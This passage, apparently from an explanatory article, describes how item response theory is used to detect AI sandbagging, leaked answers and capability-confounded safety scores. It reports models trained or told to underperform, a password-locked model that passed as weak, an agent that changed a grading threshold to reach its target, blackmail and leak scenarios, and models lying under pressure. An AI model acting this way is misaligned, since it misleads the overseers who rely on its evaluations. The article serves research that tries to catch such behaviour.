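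An overseer that misjudges a system's ability may accuse an honest system of underperforming on purpose. Taylor and colleagues organised a game in which one team prepared five models and secretly made two of them underperform, and another team tried to identify the two. One of the honest models, Yew, was a copy of the small model Llama-3.1-8B, padded with layers that do nothing so that it looked bigger. The investigators could compare Yew with the original Llama, which they knew was honest. They still put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95%, partly because it kept repeating commands that had already failed. Taylor and colleagues explain that the investigators expected the models to be more able than the original Llama. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the 95% probably overstates the investigators' confidence.

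### Which items did the system fail?

A person-fit statistic measures how improbable a pattern of passes and failures is, given the system's estimated ability. An honest system fails mostly on the harder items, so one that passes hard items and fails easy ones deserves a closer look.

Take the earlier test with items of difficulty −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and two systems that each pass three of them:

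| | Items passed | Estimated ability | Probability of the pattern | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System D | −2, −1, 0 | 0.59 | 24% | +0.99 |
| System E | 0, 1, 2 | 0.59 | 0.06% | −4.43 |

D and E each passed three items, so they get the same ability estimate, but E's pattern of results is about 403 times less likely than D's. For a fixed number of passes, the probability of a pattern falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for each logit added to the total difficulty of the passed items. The difficulties of the items D passed add up to −3 and those of the items E passed add up to +3, a difference of six logits, so the ratio is e⁶ at any ability level.

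The last column of the table contains one of the most popular person-fit statistics, l_z. If l is the natural logarithm of the pattern's probability, then

l_z = (l − expected l) / standard deviation of l

A negative value means that the pattern is less probable than usual for a system of that ability. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, gives a form that is easier to calculate. In the Rasch model, with X equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and P for the chance of a pass, it becomes

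l_z = Σ (X − P)(ability − difficulty) / √(Σ (ability − difficulty)² P(1 − P))

For these five items and an ability of 0.59, the expected value of l is −2.53 and its standard deviation is 1.107. D's pattern has an l of −1.43, so its l_z is (−1.43 + 2.53) / 1.107, or 0.99. E's pattern has an l of −7.43, so its l_z is −4.43.

Analysts often read l_z as if it followed a standard bell curve. Sinharay explains that this flags too few test takers because the ability estimate comes from the same answers used to compute l_z, which makes the values vary less than the bell curve implies. Dividing by a smaller standard deviation corrects this, but here it would move E only from −4.43 to −4.52. This test is short enough that we can count the answer patterns instead. Of the honest systems that pass exactly three of these items, 56% pass the three easiest, and about one in 720 passes the three hardest.

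Person-fit statistics work only if the items differ in difficulty. The formula weights each item by the distance between its difficulty and the system's ability, so an item that matches the ability exactly gets zero weight. If all the items were equally difficult, every pattern with three passes would be equally likely. Adaptive testing chooses items close to the system's ability, so it removes most of the variation in difficulty that a person-fit statistic depends on. An overseer who wants to use both should add some items that the system ought to find very easy.

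A bad fit can also have an innocent cause. An honest system that is good at coding but poor at planning, like Y in the earlier example, will fit poorly in a model that assumes a single ability. Sinharay advises examiners to use person-fit together with other evidence, such as seating charts and interviews, and never as proof of fraud by itself.

### A test on language models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tried person-fit on the 192 language models in their study. Their eight safety benchmarks had 5,255 items covering harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and truthfulness. "Ability" here again means readiness to give the response that the benchmark rewards. They fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which was sensible because a single factor explained only 47% of the variation between the language models across the benchmarks, while three factors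 explained 77%.

The sandbagging test used 196 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. At the start, the researchers told each model that it was being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. In the uniform version, this instruction applied to every item. In the targeted version, it applied only to the category of harm where the model was weakest, and in the triggered version, only when a certain phrase appeared. The researchers also framed the instruction in different ways, as a plain order, a persona or an incentive.

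They flagged a run if its l_z was −0.87 or lower, a cutoff that gave a 10% false-positive rate among 171 unmodified models. A standard bell curve would have put the 10% cutoff at −1.28, so setting it from real models avoided the mistake that Sinharay describes. The auditor didn't need to have seen the model being tested behave normally.

| Where the model was more cautious | Runs flagged by person-fit | Median change in estimated ability |
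|---|---|---|
| One category of harm (targeted) | 28 of 31 (90%) | +0.24 to +0.35 logits |
| Items with the trigger phrase (triggered) | 29 of 30 (97%) | +0.24 to +0.35 logits |
| Every item (uniform) | 11 of 31 (35%) | +1.69 logits |

Person-fit missed most of the uniform runs because a model that is more cautious everywhere resembles an ordinary model with a higher score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues flagged 84% of the uniform runs with a different check, which estimated each model's ability again from 40 items and compared the result with the model's past estimate. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of runs in every version.

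These rates come from few runs, so a result of 28 out of 31 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 75% to 97%. Using both checks will also flag at least as many honest models as using person-fit alone. If 10 of 1,000 systems were sandbagging selectively, a test that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would flag 9 systems correctly and 99 wrongly.

The experiment also differs from the case that worries overseers most, because the researchers prompted the models to act more cautiously, which raised their scores, and did not train them to hide an ability. The summary on the UK AI Security Institute's page for the paper calls this prompted behaviour "naive sandbagging". According to the paper, models that sandbag through training may be harder to catch. The results are good evidence that person-fit can detect inconsistent behaviour, but weaker evidence that it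 can detect a system trying to look weak.

### Holding back evenly

Suppose a system with ability 3 answers every item as though its ability were 1. Under the Rasch model, every possible set of answers is exactly as likely as it would be from an honest system with ability 1. An overseer who sees only the answers cannot tell the two systems apart, however long the test is.

This is harder to do than failing at random, since the system has to fail hard items more often than easy ones. The table compares it with a system of the same ability that throws away a random 37% of the items it could have passed:

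| Difficulty of the item | Full effort, ability 3 | Holding back evenly, as if ability 1 | Failing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 98% | 88% | 62% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 56% |
| 3 | 50% | 12% | 32% |
| Average | 79% | 50% | 50% |

A system that deliberately fails items at random does worse on easy items and better on hard ones than a less able system with the same overall score, so a long enough test would expose it.

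Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, compared a model with an artificially lowered score to one that was really weaker. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model towards the answers of a smaller Qwen model, and adjusted the strength of the change until the two scored the same. On multiple-choice questions, the altered model answered 41% of the hardest third correctly, against 15% for the weaker model. Its results also tracked difficulty less closely, with a correlation of −0.35 between correct answers and difficulty, against −0.60 for the weaker model. On tasks that required calling software tools, however, the altered model's successes and errors closely resembled the weaker model's. Gan and colleagues trained only small models, once per configuration, and their difficulty estimates rest on six models at two settings each.

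Taylor and colleagues trained a model called Cedar, based on Llama-3.3-70B, to imitate the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B unless a password appeared. In the first phase of the game, the investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They put the chance that Cedar was sandbagging at 25%, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The result shows that a very capable model can pass for a weak one under close inspection. But Cedar was trained to deceive, so the result does not show that a model would learn to hold back this smoothly without such training.

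### Scores worse than guessing

Overseers can use multiple-choice tests to detect deliberate failure from a system's answers alone. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, borrows this method from neuropsychologists, who use it on patients suspected of faking memory loss. Someone who knows none of the answers to 100 two-option questions should get about 50 right. Only about one guesser in 25,000 would get 30 or fewer, so a patient who scores that low has almost certainly recognised right answers and avoided them.

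Gan and colleagues' general rule is that a system picking letters without regard to the right answers can't have an expected score below the share of questions whose answer is the rarest correct letter. A score clearly below this floor shows that the system used information about the right answers to avoid them. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 5 to perform at 20% of its ability and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 30%, both got only 1.2% of the questions right, which a weaker model couldn't have done. The rule holds only if every reply names one of the options, since a model that often replies in the wrong format could also score below the floor. A low score also doesn't show why the system avoided the right answers, and here the models were following an instruction.

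A score above the level expected from guessing does not show whether a system could not do better or would not. Cacioli told three small models to underperform deliberately on ten-option questions, with 500 questions in each of four subjects. None of the 12 scores fell below the 10% expected from guessing, and the lowest was 15.6%. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, chose E or F 58% of the time, regardless of which option was correct. When Cacioli instead asked for the least likely answer, the two models that had largely ignored the first instruction scored as low as 2.4% and 3.0%. They were able to avoid right answers but did not take "underperform" to mean that. A more capable system could deliberately keep its score above 10%.

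### Past results, elicitation and forecasts

To detect a system that holds back evenly, the overseer needs evidence from outside the test. One kind is a drop from the system's past ability, which worked well for Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. But an update may also cause a drop. The researchers found that one model disagreed with its own answers from two months earlier on 33.6% of the items in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness, compared with the 2% they expected from repeated runs. The provider may have changed the model without changing its name. Past results also can't expose a system that has always held back, and a newly released system has no past results.

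Overseers can also get evidence from elicitation, which means trying to bring out a system's full ability with better prompts, tools or training. In the second phase of the game, Taylor and colleagues let the investigators train the models. Training on a single correct solution raised Cedar's performance so much that the investigators became 96% sure it was sandbagging. The other sandbagging model, Oak, underperformed only on computer-security puzzles. The investigators ran out of time to train it on those, but doing so in a later test raised its score by about 35 percentage points.

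A rise like this proves that the system can reach the higher score after a little training, which may be all an overseer worried about dangerous abilities needs to know. It does not prove that the system was holding back. Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so much of the 35-point gain was not hidden ability. An honest model also gained 10 points on difficult science questions. If elicitation fails to raise the score, the system may be weak or the method may be poor. For example, changing the prompt raised some honest models' scores more than Cedar's. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training mainly for removing sandbagging, because it is less reliable for detecting it. They add that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that learned to sandbag on their own.

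An overseer can also forecast the system's score from similar systems. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts the missing scores in a table of public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Suppose such a forecast puts a system's ability at 2.0, with a standard error of 0.5, and a test puts it at 0.5, with a standard error of 0.3. The gap is 2.6 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the system may have an unusual weakness rather than be holding back. The method is also unreliable for a model unlike any other in the table, and the forecast will be too low if the similar models held back too.

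*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) predicts a capability boundary, roughly the best score to expect from a given amount of training compute. An honest model can score well below the best models trained with the same compute, so a score below the boundary is weak evidence of sandbagging.

These kinds of evidence are more convincing together. If a system scores 1.5 logits below its forecast and a single worked example brings it up to the forecast, anyone who thinks it lacked the ability has to explain why one example was enough. The system might have lacked practice with the format, which the overseer can test by training it on a different task in the same format.

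### Passing items that should be too hard

System E passed the three hardest items and failed the two easiest. It might be an able system that deliberately failed the easy items, or a weak one that had obtained the answers to the hard ones. Its l_z is −4.43 either way. *TopicResponse* (2016), which applies the Rasch model to online courses, gives 111001 as the pattern of a lucky guess and 010100 as the pattern of careless mistakes. The overseer has to decide which answers are the odd ones without help from l_z.

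In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in 71 language models' answers to multiple-choice medical questions on 11 topics. They estimated each model's ability separately for each topic. When a model had low ability but passed at least three very hard items (those that fewer than 20% of models got right), the person-fit statistic usually flagged its answers. This is partly by construction, because the statistic falls whenever a weak system passes hard items. In a related finding, a version of CodeLlama passed 9.6% of the easy items and 13.7% of the medium ones.

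Luo and colleagues list models that did at least as well on a harder group of items as on an easier one. They think such models respond to the surface format of a question more than to its content, but they leave the cause open for any particular model. Some of the cases are probably noise, since the list includes differences of 0.0 and 0.1 percentage points.

Guessing could explain many unexpected passes on a multiple-choice test. Suppose a system with ability −2 meets ten items of difficulty 2. The Rasch model gives it a 1.8% chance on each, so it should pass three or more about once in 1,600 tests. If each item has four options and the system guesses whenever it doesn't know, its chance on each item is 26%, and it will pass three or more about half the time. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a model that allows for this:

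P(pass) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(ability − difficulty))

Here c is the chance of passing by guessing, and d is the highest chance of passing any system can reach, which is below 1 if even very able systems sometimes make mistakes. An overseer who leaves out c will mistake ordinary guessing for something suspicious.

The answer key may also be wrong. If the strong systems all give the correct answer and are marked wrong, the item looks extremely hard, and a weak system can pass it by giving the key's wrong answer. An overseer should therefore read the item before accusing a system of failing on purpose.

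Leaked answers are a more serious possibility. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cites a test in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming-contest problems published before 5 September 2021 but not later ones. Comparing models that have seen an item with models that haven't is difficult, because newer models are both more able and more likely to have seen it. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing each model's performance on the published question with its performance on a reworded version that has the same meaning. A model that has the skill should do equally well on both, while one that memorised the question should do better on the original. But Jo and Wilson found that harmless rewording can move accuracy by up to 15 points in either direction, so a gap on one model or a few items isn't enough to establish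 a leak.

Private items allow a similar check. The benchmark *GIM* (2026) has 615 public items and 205 private ones on a common scale. Its developers estimate each model's ability separately from the two sets, and will review any model whose estimates differ by more than twice the standard error of the difference. They found no systematic advantage on the public items. The check can reveal leaks but not guessing, because guessing would help a model equally on both sets.

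Leaks can also be hard to detect because they change an item's estimated difficulty. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, found that items whose text had appeared online had lower estimated difficulty and discrimination. If most of the systems used for calibration had seen the answer to a hard item, the item will look easy. A weak system that has memorised the answer will then pass, and its person-fit statistic will look normal. Only new items, or new wordings of the old ones, would show that it can't do the task.

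## Do safety scores measure conduct or ability?

On an ordinary test, low ability lowers the score. On a test of whether an AI agent will carry out harmful tasks, low ability can raise it, because an agent that tries and fails has done no harm. Overseers use such tests to learn about a system's propensity (what it tends to do, as distinct from what it is able to do), but the score mixes the two:

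harmful tasks completed = share attempted × share completed when attempted

| | Attempts | Completes when it tries | Harmful tasks completed | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System F | 80% | 20% | 16% | 84% |
| System G | 30% | 90% | 27% | 73% |

F gets the better score although it attempts more than twice as many harmful tasks. If a better scaffold raised its completion rate to 90%, its safety score would fall to 28% even though it would attempt no more harmful tasks than before.

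High ability can also make a system look safe. Some safety tests check whether a model knows which action is ethical or which statement is true, and more capable models know more. A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give this as one reason to distrust overall safety scores.

### Safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used that word for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety, and measured how easily common benchmarks allow it. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests and found the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. This combination, the first principal component, captured about 71% of the variation, and it gave each model a single capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and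 each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer:

| Benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what everyday morality requires | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Using the answer given in the text | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling a gap in the text with a stereotype | −0.37 |
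| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA resemble capability tests. The benchmarks with negative correlations come closer to measuring conduct, but their scores still vary with ability. A correlation of −0.67 means that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

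A model can identify an action as unethical and still take it. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, put agents under pressure to reach a performance target they could not reach honestly. Grok-4.20 broke the rules in 49 of its 78 runs. When the researchers later had it judge its own transcripts, it identified 46 of the 49 violations as unethical, so it would presumably do well on a test of ethical knowledge.

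The scoring rule can also make a safety score depend on ability. Suppose one model is 90% sure of every answer and right 90% of the time, while another is 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both report their uncertainty accurately, so their calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, is zero. But the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome, is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second, where lower is better. Ren, Basart and colleagues found that language models' Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

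A high correlation between safety and ability scores does not prove that a safety benchmark measures ability. More capable models are often newer, and their developers may have given them more safety training, so both scores could rise for separate reasons. The method is most useful for identifying benchmarks on which a higher score needs an explanation other than greater ability before anyone calls it progress in safety.

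### Four safety tests for agents

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, looked for the same problem in tests of agents. They ran up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks with several steps. InjecAgent and AgentDojo hide malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, to see whether it follows them. In R-Judge, the model reads records of other agents' behaviour and decides whether they were unsafe. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so most of the comparisons use the other three. The table gives six of the 18 models that completed all three, with their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science:

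| Model | GPQA | AgentHarm safety | InjecAgent resistance | R-Judge: harmless records judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| o3-mini | 77% | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-Large | 44% | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the second-lowest GPQA score of the 18 models and the best AgentHarm score. AgentHarm's safety score is 1 minus the average share of each harmful task that the agent completed, so a refusal and a failed attempt both count as safe. We can't tell from the score whether Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused the tasks or mostly failed at them.

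Its InjecAgent score depends heavily on how invalid replies are counted. Only 116 of its 300 replies were in a valid format, and it resisted the attack in 32% of those. Its resistance falls to 12% if every invalid reply counts as a successful attack, and rises to 74% if every invalid reply counts as safe. The figure for o3-mini is 87% under all three rules because it always replied in a valid format.

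Inability does not explain the AgentHarm ranking as a whole. Mistral-Nemo did worse than Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA and got a poor safety score, while o3-mini had the highest GPQA score and was among the safest. Across the 18 models, the rank correlation between the two tests is only about 0.1. Ability may hardly matter, or some models may have been safe because they were weak and others because their developers had trained them well. The refusal rate, as counted by a second AI judge, had a correlation of 0.69 with AgentHarm safety, so refusals explain much of the ranking but not all.

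Wang and colleagues also compared ability, measured by GPQA and the general-knowledge test MMLU, with two kinds of behaviour outside the four benchmarks. Ability had a correlation of +0.60 with success on ordinary customer-service tasks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional workplace scenarios. More able models therefore tended to do better on the customer-service tasks but behave worse in the workplace scenarios.

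The second figure is uncertain. Its 95% interval ran from −0.85 to +0.09, and when Wang and colleagues enlarged the panel from 21 models to 40, the correlation shrank to −0.16. Among the 19 new models alone, it was +0.07. The change could itself be due to chance. Similarly, among seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm seemed to do badly on R-Judge (a correlation of −0.64), but among 18 models the correlation was +0.02.

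The developer seems to matter more than ability. Among three models with similar capability scores, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking in 99% of its decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

R-Judge's official score, F1, gives no direct credit for recognising harmless records, so a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69, above five of the 21 models with valid results. How much ability seems to matter also depends on the metric. MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy but only 0.16 with the share of harmless records that a model judged harmless, although both measures come from the same answers.

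### What is inside a safety benchmark?

A single benchmark can contain some questions that depend on conduct and others that depend on ability. *BenchMIRT* (September 2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, looks for both kinds with a version of item response theory that allows several abilities. Ai2 fitted it to the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six that test reasoning and ten from its safety suite. Without information about which benchmarks tested reasoning and which tested safety, the method found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. Repeated runs gave the same two.

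Most questions about jailbreaks and harmful content fell on the safety dimension, as their authors intended. The exceptions matter for anyone who averages such benchmarks:

- **BBQ**, a test of social bias, depended much more on reasoning. One question concerns a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber, and a model can get it wrong through prejudice or by losing track of who did what.
- **WildJailbreak** divided in two. Its harmful prompts fell mainly on the safety dimension and its harmless ones, which test for excessive refusal, mainly on reasoning.
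- **WMDP**, a test of dangerous knowledge, also depended more on reasoning, but in reverse. It counts not knowing the answer as the desired result, so better reasoners got lower scores.
- **HarmBench** was mostly about safety, except for its requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

BBQ scores rise with reasoning ability and WMDP scores fall with it, so a change in ability alone could raise or lower an average of the two.

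The method groups questions that the same models tend to pass, and people then name the groups. If developers taught their newer models to reason better and to stop refusing harmless requests at about the same time, the two skills would look like one. The reasoning explanation is plausible for BBQ, given the content of its questions, but less clear for the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), a separate study of HarmBench, also found that one dimension was not enough to describe the results, but couldn't identify what the others represented. The number of dimensions also depends on the tests and models, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three across eight safety benchmarks.

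### Adjusting for a capability score

The simplest way to separate conduct from ability is to compare systems of similar ability. Wang and colleagues ranked models on capability, on a safety benchmark and on a behaviour measured outside that benchmark. They used the capability ranks to predict the other two sets of ranks, and checked whether the errors in those predictions were correlated. After this adjustment, safety scores on AgentHarm still correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Both tests therefore seem to measure a willingness to comply with harmful requests that general knowledge doesn't explain. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97 after allowing for similarities between models from the same developer.

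The adjustment works only if the capability score measures the ability the safety test requires. MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge, whereas an agent in AgentHarm has to use tools and follow a plan. A model that answers science questions well but uses tools badly would still look safe after the adjustment.

For agents, it may be better to record refusals, failed attempts and completed tasks separately. WASP, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues mention, similarly distinguishes an attacker's partial progress from a completed attack. In the opening example, separate records would give attempt rates of 80% for F and 30% for G, without a capability score. This method works only if the system gets far enough to show what it is trying to do.

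### Flagging lost ability

To judge whether training has made a model behave worse, the overseer can compare it with the version from before the training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. Such training can also damage a model's abilities, and an AI judge may mistake a confused answer for a malicious one.

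The researchers trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misconduct before and after training. They excluded incoherent answers from the scoring. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no rise in misconduct. They also measured science knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and flagged a result as doubtful if misconduct rose while the average of these three scores fell by more than five percentage points.

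Two models lost that much ability on average. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points and also had the largest rise in misconduct, 0.57 on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 points, but its misconduct rose by only 0.22, about the same as for two models that lost no ability. Domingues and colleagues conclude that lost ability may explain part of Ministral's result but can't explain the rises in general.

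The flag is reliable only if the three tests cover the abilities that matter. A model could lose 12 points on instruction-following and nothing on the other two without triggering it. Qwen3-8B got no flag because its average ability score rose by a point, but its share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 points, and its misconduct rate is based only on the coherent answers that remained. A flag also doesn't show how much of a rise in misconduct came from lost ability. Training can make a model both less able and worse behaved, so an overseer who discarded every flagged result would miss real misconduct.

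### Asking what the model believes first

A model that makes a false statement may be lying or mistaken. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate the two by establishing what the model believes. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has four steps:

1. Give the model a task that puts it under pressure to misstate the fact, such as writing a press statement.
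2. In separate conversations, ask about the fact three times in a neutral way, with two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no.
3. Have an AI judge work out which answer each reply commits to.
4. Count a lie if the statement under pressure contradicts a consistent belief.

Accuracy depends on whether a model's belief is true, and honesty on whether its statement matches that belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest, with rank correlations of +0.87 and −0.60 respectively. A test that only checked whether statements were true could have missed this difference. The highest reported rate of lying was 63%, for Grok 2. These models are now old.

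Ability can still affect the honesty score, because MASK doesn't count a lie when the model evades the question or has no consistent belief. Suppose two models each lie on 40% of the questions on which they have a belief, but the more capable one has beliefs on 90% of the questions and the weaker one on 50%. The more capable model then lies on 36% of all questions and the weaker one on 20%, so the weaker one looks more honest. This could account for some of the −0.60. Counting only the questions on which each model has a belief would give both models 40%, but it would compare them on different questions.

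Some of the examples avoid this problem. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that one of MASK's six categories puts the relevant facts in the model's instructions, so there is no need to find out what the model believes. All the models then start with the same information, although a weak one may still misread it.

MASK also assumes that models answer the neutral questions sincerely. A model that recognised the test could give the same false answer every time, and MASK would record the lie as an honest mistake. To make the examples look less like a test, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues had people write them and avoided stock names such as "ABC Company".

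### A response curve for propensities

In the Rasch model, more ability always raises the chance of success, but a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, but a very cautious system will take the $10 and a reckless one will gamble on the $500.

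They therefore give each item a lower and an upper limit, with an ideal band between them:

P(success) = k / [(1 + e^−a(propensity − lower limit)) × (1 + e^−a(upper limit − propensity))]

The parameter *a* sets how steep the sides of the curve are, and *k* scales the curve so that the chance of success is 100% in the middle of the band. At either limit the chance is about 50%. In the example, where the limits for risk aversion are −3 and 1 and the basic slope is 1, a system with a risk aversion of −1 always chooses well, one at 1 does so 54% of the time, and one at 2 does so 17% of the time. If the upper limit is infinitely high, more of the trait never lowers the chance of success, and the formula becomes the two-parameter model of ability.

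A single failure does not show whether the system's propensity is above or below the band, so the test needs items with different limits. GPT-4.1 set the limits from written guidelines. To keep ability out of the results, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues made the items so easy that a system should fail only because of its propensity. They used instructions to push models from six families towards one extreme or the other, and found that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on others. Combining propensity with ability gave better predictions than either alone.

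The first study covered four traits: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and a readiness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) reports that the last trait affected results on two benchmarks where half the questions can't be answered from the text supplied. An overseer who modelled only ability would attribute the resulting errors to poor reading comprehension.

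The approach assumes that a propensity estimated on easy items carries over to hard ones, and that the AI annotator put the limits in the right places. It also hasn't shown that a tendency produced by an instruction works like one acquired in training.

### When ability changes conduct

The discussion so far has treated ability as something to remove from a safety score. But ability can also change what a system does, and in those cases removing it hides a real difference in conduct. The experiments by Li and colleagues include two examples, both from comparisons of a smaller and a larger model in the same family.

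In one scenario, an agent had to grade students under a fixed policy and reach a pass rate of at least 85%. The smaller gpt-oss model ran the grading program, got the true pass rate of 71%, and stopped. The larger one read the program's code, found that it could change the passing grade, and tried lower grades until every student passed. In another scenario, an agent had to recommend tests for a patient with severe abdominal pain and fever while keeping costs down. The smaller Qwen3.6 model left out a CT scan to stay within $500. The larger one recognised a possible surgical emergency, included the scan, and accepted the poor cost rating.

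The overall results went in opposite directions too:

| Family | Violations, smaller model | Violations, larger model | Only the larger model broke the rules | Only the smaller model broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 29% | 36% | 10 of 80 runs | 4 of 80 runs |
| Qwen3.6 | 44% | 29% | 1 of 80 runs | 13 of 80 runs |

A split as uneven as 10 to 4 would happen by chance about 18% of the time, so the gpt-oss totals are weak evidence. The grading transcript, however, clearly shows how greater ability led to the violation. The two Qwen models may differ in training as well as size.

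Suppose stronger systems break the rules more often because they find more loopholes, and the usual rate is 20% for weak systems and 40% for strong ones. After scores are adjusted for ability, a weak system at 20% and a strong one at 40% both look average. The adjusted scores fairly compare how well the developers trained their systems, but they would be a bad basis for deciding which system to release, because the strong one would break the rules twice as often.

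The correlation between ability and safety can't show whether to adjust safety scores for ability. It could be negative because more capable systems attempt more harmful tasks, or because they complete more of the ones they attempt, as in the example of F and G. An overseer has to read the transcripts to tell which. Using easy test items doesn't solve the problem either. The larger gpt-oss model had to read the grading program to cheat, so a test that didn't require that skill would not have revealed the cheating.

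## What happens when training rewards mix ability and difficulty?

Developers use passes and failures to describe a system, and also as rewards to train it. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts an item, a checker or judge marks the attempt, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. If the reward depends on ability and difficulty as well as on the quality of the attempt, training may reinforce the wrong things. Whether this happens depends largely on what the developer compares each attempt with.

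### Rewards for single steps

Grading only the final answer of a long mathematical solution gives a system little guidance. Developers therefore train process reward models, which score each step. Training such a model requires many steps labelled correct or incorrect, and paying experts to label them is expensive.

In a cheaper method, a language model called the helper writes several continuations of the solution, often eight, from the step being judged. A program then compares their final answers with the known one. Under the usual rule, the step counts as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer.

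The label therefore depends on the helper as well as the step. Suppose the step is correct but much of the problem remains. A helper that succeeds in 2% of its continuations will fail all eight 85% of the time (0.98⁸), and so label the correct step as incorrect. A helper that succeeds in half of its continuations will make the same mistake 0.4% of the time (0.5⁸).

A stronger helper avoids that error but causes the opposite one. If the step is wrong but the helper repairs the mistake in 30% of its continuations, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the eight will succeed and the wrong step will count as correct. If the helper repairs the mistake in only 2% of its continuations, the chance is 15%.

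In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that a step's correctness is a property of the solution and shouldn't depend on which model continues from it. They compared labels from seven Qwen helpers with human labels. Accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%, and a general model with 32 billion parameters did worse than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

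### Correcting the labels

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, correct for the helper's ability by measuring how often it solves the whole problem from the beginning:

corrected label = success rate from the step / success rate from the beginning (at most 1)

Suppose a weak helper solves a problem 40% of the time from the beginning and 30% of the time from a certain step, while a strong helper solves it 80% of the time from the beginning and 60% from that step. The uncorrected labels for the step are 0.3 and 0.6, but the corrected label is 0.75 for both helpers.

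The division removes the effect of the helper's ability only if a stronger helper raises both success rates in the same proportion. Under the Rasch model, the proportions differ. If a bad step makes the problem 1 logit harder, a weak helper's success rate might fall from 12% to 5% and a strong helper's from 88% to 73%, giving corrected labels of 0.40 and 0.83 for the same step. Under that model, the developer should compare log-odds instead, because they fall by 1 for both helpers.

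Ding and colleagues also drop problems that the helper rarely solves. They use the corrected labels only near the first apparent mistake, because helpers often detect mistakes a step or two late. Measured against human labels, the share of noisy labels fell from 56.2% to 19.1% with a Llama helper and from 51.8% to 29.4% with a Qwen helper. Dropping the hard problems probably accounts for part of the fall.

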